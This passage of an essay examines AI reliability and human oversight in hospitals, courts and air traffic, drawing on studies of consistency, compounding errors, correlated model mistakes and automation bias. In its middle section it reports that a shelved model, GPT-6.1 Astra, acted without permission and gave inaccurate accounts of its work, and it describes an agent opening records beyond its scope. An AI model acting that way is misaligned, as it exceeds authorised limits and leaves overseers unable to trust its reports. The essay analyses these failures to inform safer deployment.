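Courts have more choice. A small claims court could require every claim to fit a standard form with a fixed list of disputes and documents, which would make cases much easier for software to process. But a tenant whose problem wasn't on the list would find it harder to bring a case at all, and the court's productivity figures wouldn't include her.

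## Reliability and how it can be shown

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function correctly for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers made driverless metros dependable partly by limiting what could happen on the track, and any claim about reliability should state such limits. "99% reliable" means little by itself, because it could describe two very different prescribing systems, one that fails once in a hundred patients and one that fails once in a hundred days.

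*On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines reliability to include a deadline, so the software must plan and carry out a successful response in time. Under this definition, an air traffic agent that finds a perfect route 30 seconds too late has failed. The paper also points out that AI planning software can fail even when the program has no bugs.

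### Accuracy, consistency, safety and scope

Average accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right, doesn't show whether the system's failures are predictable. Suppose two AI agents each arrange 80% of hospital discharges correctly. The first fails only with patients who take complicated combinations of drugs, and it fails with them every time. The second has a 20% chance of failing with any patient. A hospital could learn to keep those patients with complicated prescriptions away from the first agent, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

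*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures this difference by running the same task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent with the predictable failures would score 1, and the other would score 0.36. Consistency is useful only if the system is also accurate, since a system that doubles every dose is perfectly consistent.

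Safety depends on what happens when the system is wrong. ChestLink makes a harmless error when it sends a normal X-ray to a radiologist, and a dangerous one when it clears an X-ray that shows a tumour. To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 8% of tasks therefore scores 0.98, and so does an agent that commits serious ones in 2%. Most hospitals would much prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster, but the safety score can hide one too.

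*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that most failures by AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. It recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the result. An agent that opened three other patients' records before booking the right follow-up appointment would get full marks on a test that checked only the appointment.

Opening those records would exceed the system's authorised scope, meaning the actions it has permission to take. A system can become more capable while getting worse at staying within its scope. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra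 release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model carried on without asking permission, and that it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing this as a trade-off. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "laziness", where a model gives up on a hard task. An agent that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks, but sometimes the obstacle is that nobody has authorised the next step. The press accounts give no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how bad the problem was. They are fairly credible, though, because a company has little reason to invent faults in a product it was about to sell. For a public service, the most worrying fault is the agent's inaccurate accounts of its work, since a hospital that audited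 an agent by reading its reports would miss these cases.

### Errors add up over long tasks

Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to arrange a discharge and gets each step right 99% of the time. If one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing correctly is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

An agent that looks almost perfect at each step still gets the discharge wrong for two patients in five. To complete 99% of discharges correctly, it could make only about one error per 5,000 steps.

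This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Real agents sometimes do. If this one caught and corrected half of its errors, it would finish about 78% of discharges correctly, which is a big improvement but still far from good enough for it to act alone.

METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If an agent had a 50% horizon of two hours and a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 39 minutes and its 99% horizon would be less than two minutes.

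The measured gap was even larger than this simple model predicts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them about a third as long. Agents evidently failed some short tasks that the simple model predicts they would pass. The AI models tested are now old, and METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the exact ratio may not apply to a current agent in a hospital. But a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what to delegate, because no hospital would accept a 50% failure rate.

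Rabanser and colleagues tested reliability more directly in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' software tools fail.

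Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy improved much more. Agents that could do a task often didn't succeed on every attempt, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to approach a problem. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. This would matter in a clinic, where patients describe the same symptom, such as chest pain, in different ways.

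Recent models broke the rules of the customer service task much less often than earlier ones, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. On the research tasks, though, they had not become better at identifying their wrong answers, which a system needs to do if it is to hand doubtful cases to a person.

The study by Rabanser and colleagues included only 26 customer service tasks, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken the rules. The researchers also used only one software setup for each set of tasks, so a better setup might produce steadier agents. The study is good evidence that an agent's accuracy and reliability can differ, but it doesn't measure how reliable a clinical or legal agent would be.

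### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes *n* decisions in a test without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system makes n decisions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 such decisions, that limit is 0.03%. A health service that issued a million prescriptions a year could still have up to 300 bad ones at that rate.

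The rule also applies to hours of operation. Falcon, one of Project Bluebird's air traffic agents, kept simulated aircraft apart for 90 minutes in its exam. That result shows with 95% confidence only that Falcon would let aircraft get too close to each other fewer than two times an hour on average.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that every answer was graded accurately and that the system hasn't changed since the test. It also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases to come, which is often untrue for hospital software.

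Epic, a major American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it; chance alone would give 50%. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the figure at Michigan was 63%. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

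Some of the drop may have come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis, but a hospital needs the model to work with its own patients and its own definition. Newer models may well adapt better to unfamiliar places, but their performance can still vary from site to site. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), for example, finds that agreement between AI and human marks depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. Ten thousand error-free decisions in Los Angeles are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in a Riverside court if the cases, forms or staff are different.

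### Why testing can't reach aviation's targets

Aviation has some of the strictest published targets for reliability. The best known requires an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite this target and note that it excluded software faults. They also cite a planned FAA air traffic control system in which one key computer system could be down for no more than three seconds a year.

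A target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours can be justified. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Even if a system met the target, there would be about a 10% chance of it failing catastrophically at least once in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Nobody could confirm by testing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies day and night would reduce this to 342 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument for NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would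 take an average of 114 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after watching a system run perfectly. If the observer knew nothing about it beforehand and it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the system will run a million hours without failure must already have been confident before the test started.

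Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Testing tends to find the common faults first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to show up. Butler and Finelli used data from one program to estimate that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Retraining an AI model to fix one error may also change its behaviour elsewhere, so the count of error-free decisions should arguably restart at zero.

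Both papers treat the software as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs. Butler and Finelli also assume that the chance of failure is the same for every input, though they say the problem would be harder without this assumption. Their most important condition is that the system makes many decisions in a short time. The table shows the average testing time needed to reveal one failure in a system that just met their target, if each test took a tenth of a second.

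| How often the system receives an input in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A system that makes few decisions can therefore be tested thoroughly if a computer can simulate them much faster than real time. Air traffic flow management seems suitable, since managers revise a plan over hours. Courts also decide slowly, but nobody could check a million simulated custody judgments. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

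Simulation has also become much faster since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but say the main doubt is then whether the test can be trusted. Project Bluebird could run an agent through a billion simulated hours, but its digital twin predicts descents only roughly, so those hours would mostly show that the agent was reliable in the twin.

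Many public services don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. The trial of LumineticsCore, for example, was large enough to show roughly how often the software misses eye disease. Littlewood and Strigini argue that human surgeons are quite prone to failure, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk. The impossibility of testing for such rare failures is a strong objection to letting AI separate aircraft alone, but a weak one to letting it screen eyes.

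### Ways around the limits of testing

Formal proof is one alternative to waiting for failures. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. But the proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a description of the system rather than to the system in the real world. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

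A more basic problem with proving a trained model correct is that nobody can write a complete specification of, for instance, what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. A hospital could still prove, for example, that the software around the model never lets a prescription above the maximum dose reach the pharmacy. That wouldn't show that the dose was right for the patient, but it would rule out some of the worst errors.

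Simple backup systems seem the most promising of these approaches. A complicated system does the work, and a much simpler one steps in when something dangerous is about to happen. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A backup can help a great deal even if it fails that often. If an AI controller made a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and a simple alarm system failed to catch one in 10,000 of those errors, a dangerous error would get through once in 10 million hours. Engineers could plausibly test both of those numbers, though multiplying them assumes that the two systems fail independently.

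A very simple backup might contain no faults. Suppose engineers have good grounds to be 99% sure of this, and the main system fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if a faulty backup always failed when the main system did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be at most 1 in 100,000. This calculation uses the engineers' confidence that the backup has no faults instead of an estimate of how often it fails. Littlewood and Strigini thought that such "possibly perfect" designs deserved more attention. A large language model is far too complicated to be the backup, but it could be the main system.

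Operating history gives evidence that no laboratory test can match, because it comes from real conditions. But it becomes available only after people have started relying on the system, and it can mislead. Littlewood and Strigini mention that Bell's telephone exchanges in the United States reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. A good record also applies only to a particular version in a particular setting. If a supplier replaces the model every few months, a hospital may never accumulate much history with any one version.

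A developer's record with earlier products is even weaker evidence. If we knew nothing about a company's method beforehand, and all ten systems it has produced were reliable, the probability that the next one will be reliable is 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance that it will fail to meet the standard, which is far too high for an aircraft.

Aviation regulators certified software on the quality of the engineering process, without requiring a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this demanded extreme reliability but accepted evidence that couldn't establish it. Defenders of the practice later used the same argument to support it, since regulators can't reasonably require a test that nobody can perform. Airliners that depend on software have a good safety record overall, which supports the regulators, but that evidence came from flights that were already carrying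 passengers. The process also relied on engineers tracing each requirement to code that somebody wrote. They can't do this with the internal numbers of a trained model, so a safety case would have to fill that gap with other evidence.

### When the backup fails too

Suppose two independent systems each fail once in 1,000 decisions, and the service makes an error only when both fail. The probability is:

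0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures come from a cause they share, such as the same faulty data. The shared failures alone have a probability of:

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

This is about 50 times worse, and a third system with the same weakness would barely help. Engineers call it a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables or misleads several components meant to back each other up. This happened to NATS in 2023, when its main and backup flight-planning systems both stopped while processing the same flight plan.

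Using different software for the backup helps less than one would expect. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran each version on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of them, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions gives some gain over using a single one.

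Testing can't show that two very reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about 1,000 times less often. An engineer could test them for 100 years, probably never see a joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they were independent.

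### Different models, same mistakes

Taking a vote among several AI models would catch errors very well if their errors were unrelated, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, and so were more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

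Part of this may be because test questions sometimes have wrong official answers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 customer service tasks in their test set because Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found errors in the other 24. If the official answer is wrong, all the good models will give the correct one and appear to make the same mistake. The more accurate the models, the larger the share of their apparent errors that could come from this. Wrong official answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the 60% may be somewhat too high.

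Voting has another weakness when some models are much less accurate than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions reviewed by legal experts. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model was right 90.5% of the time and the weakest 57.7%. With a gap that wide, the weaker models could outvote the best one, and a simple vote might be less accurate than the best model alone.

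The models did much worse when they had to write their own answers, and only about half of the laws they cited were correct. They had no internet access, so a legal tool that looked up the statutes should do better. But if two tools searched the same incomplete database, its gaps could introduce new errors that both tools share.

Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no vote among models can produce the right answer if every model is wrong. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only 2.3%. The finding comes from a preprint by a single author at a company, and with only 17 such problems, the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%. Whatever the exact rate, looking at models two at a time can make a large group seem safer than it is.

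Choosing a checker less similar to the model it checks may help more than adding another leading model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. Leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open model, which anyone can download, was 0.07. The open models were also less accurate on that test, so a hospital that used one to check prescriptions would get more false alarms. A fixed dose limit is even less like a language model, and so is a pharmacist who works out the dose before seeing the machine's answer.

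## Human oversight

Human oversight is review by a person who has the power, time, information and skill to change or stop what the system does. If software drafts 60 repeat prescriptions an hour, a pharmacist who reviews them all has a minute for each. Even with unlimited time, she couldn't spot a drug that will damage a patient's kidneys unless she could see the kidney tests and knew how to read them. And if she works out a dose for herself and finds that the system got it wrong, her check is useful only if the hospital lets her refuse the prescription.

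The information a human reviewer needs to catch an AI system's mistake is easy to overlook. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give the example of discharge software that sends home a patient who can't walk on level ground, although he lives in a building with stairs and no lift. A reviewer who saw only his medical record, which doesn't mention the stairs, would probably approve the discharge.

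Institutions use the word "oversight" for three jobs. A decider reaches her own conclusion and treats the machine's output as one piece of evidence. Someone with a veto lets the system proceed and steps in if something looks wrong. A signer approves the output without really examining it. Deciders and signers can be hard to tell apart in the records, since both click the same button. Janhonen and colleagues argue that software sold as "decision support" becomes "decision substitution" when no clinician could assess its reasons in the time available. A system that only drafts decisions can then have nearly as much autonomy as one that acts alone.

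### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation weakens the people who are supposed to supervise it. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify. The operator handles the rest, which tends to include the rare and difficult cases, and has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but skills fade without practice, and people learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. In plants run by hand, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do that.

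Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a fully attentive operator would have to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it made better decisions than the operator, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

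Bainbridge argued that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and whose skills later operators might not have. Hospitals that adopt AI now are in a similar position, since nearly all of their doctors trained without it. Researchers have begun to measure how much skill these doctors lose when they use it.

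The paper reports no experiment of its own. Its argument applies very well to a controller watching an AI agent separate aircraft, but less well to a judge reading a draft judgment, because the case doesn't change while she reads. "Impossible" is also too strong where an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, a clerk can confirm in a minute that a precedent exists, even if the software that cited it can draw on far more law than she knows.

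### When review adds errors

Reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, but they also change some answers that were right. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *m* the share of its errors that are still wrong after review, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

final error rate = *e*·*m* + (1 − *e*)·*o*

Suppose a prescribing system is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewer misses 60% of the errors and introduces errors into 1% of the correct prescriptions. In 1,000 prescriptions, the reviewer corrects eight errors and adds nearly ten, which raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.2% (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01).

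Review reduces errors only when *e*(1 − *m*) is greater than (1 − *e*)·*o*. The table shows the example with one number changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Error rate without review | Error rate with review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.2% |
| Reviewer misses 30% of errors instead of 60% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Reviewer spoils 0.2% of correct outputs instead of 1% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Machine is wrong 10% of the time | 10% | 6.9% |
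| Machine is wrong 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 1.3% |

In the last row, a reviewer who helped with a poor system becomes a liability when the supplier improves it, even though she works as well as before. She may even work less well, because people tend to stop looking for errors they rarely find.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which can make review look worse than it is. If the eight prescriptions the reviewer fixes would have caused serious allergic reactions, and the ten she wrongly changes only switch patients to a slightly less effective drug, the hospital should keep her as a reviewer.

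A hospital could also have the reviewer check fewer cases. Suppose the software flags the 10% of prescriptions for which its confidence is lowest, and these contain half of its errors. If she reviews only those, she has ten times as long for each one, and the final error rate is about 1.7%, lower than if she reviewed everything or nothing. This works only if the software can identify which of its answers are doubtful, and Rabanser and colleagues found no improvement in this ability on research tasks.

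### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, give some idea of how large *m* can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The final column of the table applies the review formula to the results, using a machine error rate of 30%.

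| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

By this calculation, a radiologist who accepted every suggestion unread would have done better than the two less experienced groups. The comparison is a little unfair to those groups, because radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories on the scale and not every disagreement would harm a patient. Diagnostic Imaging also notes that the study did not compare these results with unaided reading, so nobody knows how many of the 12 misleading cases the radiologists would have got right without AI.

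AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller pilot study that made that comparison. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. So *m* was about 61%, close to the figure in the prescribing example, but readers missed 29% of those cancers even when working alone. But readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21% unaided. These percentages are rough, because the study had only ten readers and 14 cancers missed by the tool. They still suggest that doctors are better at dismissing a machine's false alarm than at noticing what it has overlooked, which is a problem for a service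 that relies on people to catch missed cancers.

Language models cause the same problem. In the 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, the drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, so a hospital can't assume that a training course will solve the problem.

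Doctors also ignore good advice. In a trial of an older model, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving doctors access to it (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the doctors' scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the gap may come from how the doctors phrased their questions, but they evidently left a lot of correct information unused.

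These experiments included far more deliberate errors than a hospital would tolerate, and a doctor with a real patient may be more careful. The MASAI breast screening trial was more encouraging, since radiologists with AI support caught a larger share of cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. A person and a machine can do well together despite automation bias, provided that the machine seldom makes errors that the person would have caught alone.

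### Judges who override a score

Bail hearings are the best place to study oversight in court because American judges have worked with risk scores for years. The scores come from fairly simple statistical formulas, so bail hearings provide evidence of how judges treat recommendations but little evidence of what current AI could predict.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues) analyses 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit.

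A judge's accuracy is hard to measure because, when someone can't pay bail and stays in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released. Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the score gets around this, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Suppose the judge releases 62 such people per 100 cases without the score and 60 with it. The score must then have led to two more unnecessary bail decisions per 100 cases, though nobody can identify the individual cases.

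The score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by only about six percentage points. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more people facing cash bail unnecessarily. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge's own decisions were preferable if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.8 times as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. The results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

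Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that nine in ten judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm at choosing which defendants to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants, for example, they estimated how many of the 70 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised this misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

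The other tenth of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to factors the algorithm didn't have data on, such as mental health, drug use and whether the defendant had any money. The weaker judges relied too much on poor predictors like an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

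The two studies measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests who is better at ranking defendants by risk and ignores how strict the algorithm is. The Dane County analysis assessed the recommendations as they were, including their strictness. A formula that ranked people well but recommended requiring bail from too many of them could outperform judges in the first comparison and still do worse in the second. The studies also covered different judges and formulas. Angelova and colleagues had no randomised trial and had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, although their result held up under several methods.

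A recommendation can also change what a judge decides without making her better informed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed how much judges risked by making certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can share the blame if the release goes wrong.

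### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. With less than a minute left, a controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) told them to climb. TCAS units on nearby aircraft communicate to pick opposite manoeuvres, so the one on the DHL jet told its crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS but the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

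The controller had the power and the skill to separate the aircraft, but he lacked time and information. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual conflict warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own radar but couldn't get through to him. Above all, he didn't know what instructions the pilots had received from TCAS. The DHL crew reported their descent by radio, but he was dealing with another aircraft and missed it.

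The pilots had no clear rule for what to do when a controller and TCAS disagreed. The Russian crew's manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an addition to it, while other guidance told pilots to follow TCAS, and international procedures were ambiguous. The danger was already known, because seventeen months earlier two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS.

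In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization established that pilots must follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. TCAS was given priority because it had more recent data than the controller and because its instructions work only if both crews obey them. The two aircraft that collided at Überlingen would probably have avoided each other if both crews had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller.

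TCAS is conventional software with one narrow job, so its priority over air traffic controllers is a poor precedent for obeying AI systems in general. The case does show that letting a person contradict a machine can be dangerous when neither receives the other's instructions. A hospital that lets both an AI system and a nurse adjust the same drug pump would need to decide in advance whose setting prevails, and ensure that each receives the other's changes.

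### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight in his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also says the policies do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it couldn't defend on its merits. If the system fails, the agency can blame the reviewer.

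Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before they start. He doesn't conclude that they should let the software run without reviewers.

There are good reasons to keep human reviewers even if they catch few errors. Some have information that the software lacks, as the best bail judges did. Reviewers may also stop rare, absurd mistakes, such as an adult dose prescribed for a child, that hardly affect the average error rate. And institutions often learn that something is wrong with the software from cases in which reviewers disagree with it. Without reviewers, a hospital might discover a fault only when patients came back sicker.

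None of this answers Green's main point that a reviewer's presence isn't evidence of safety. An agency that relies on a reviewer should know at least roughly what her *m* and *o* are. Without these figures, it is hard to accept "a human makes the final decision" as a safety argument for SMART or for the California courts' drafting tool. The agency can't get those figures just by asking reviewers how well they do. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which nearly half of clinicians' errors with AI support were linked to the AI's misleading suggestions, yet the clinicians interviewed denied being misled.

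### Designs that improve review

An institution can have the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the machine's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants accepted wrong AI suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Choosing ingredients is very different from diagnosing pneumonia, so the result may not hold in hospitals. Deciding first also takes as long as working without the machine, so most of the time saved is lost. A court or hospital might require this step in a random one case in ten, which would also show how often its staff and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

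Warnings can direct attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain could be smaller in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors in the study. The three rating models might also share ChatGPT's mistakes and mark them green.

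*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that showing people the reasons for an AI system's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

Another popular idea is to make reviewers feel more responsible. Dratsch recommends it in an article by RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his experiment, but the evidence from courts is discouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Public pressure seems to have made the judges more cautious about their careers without improving their predictions. A private review of a doctor's past decisions might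 work better, since she could learn which of her overrides were mistakes.

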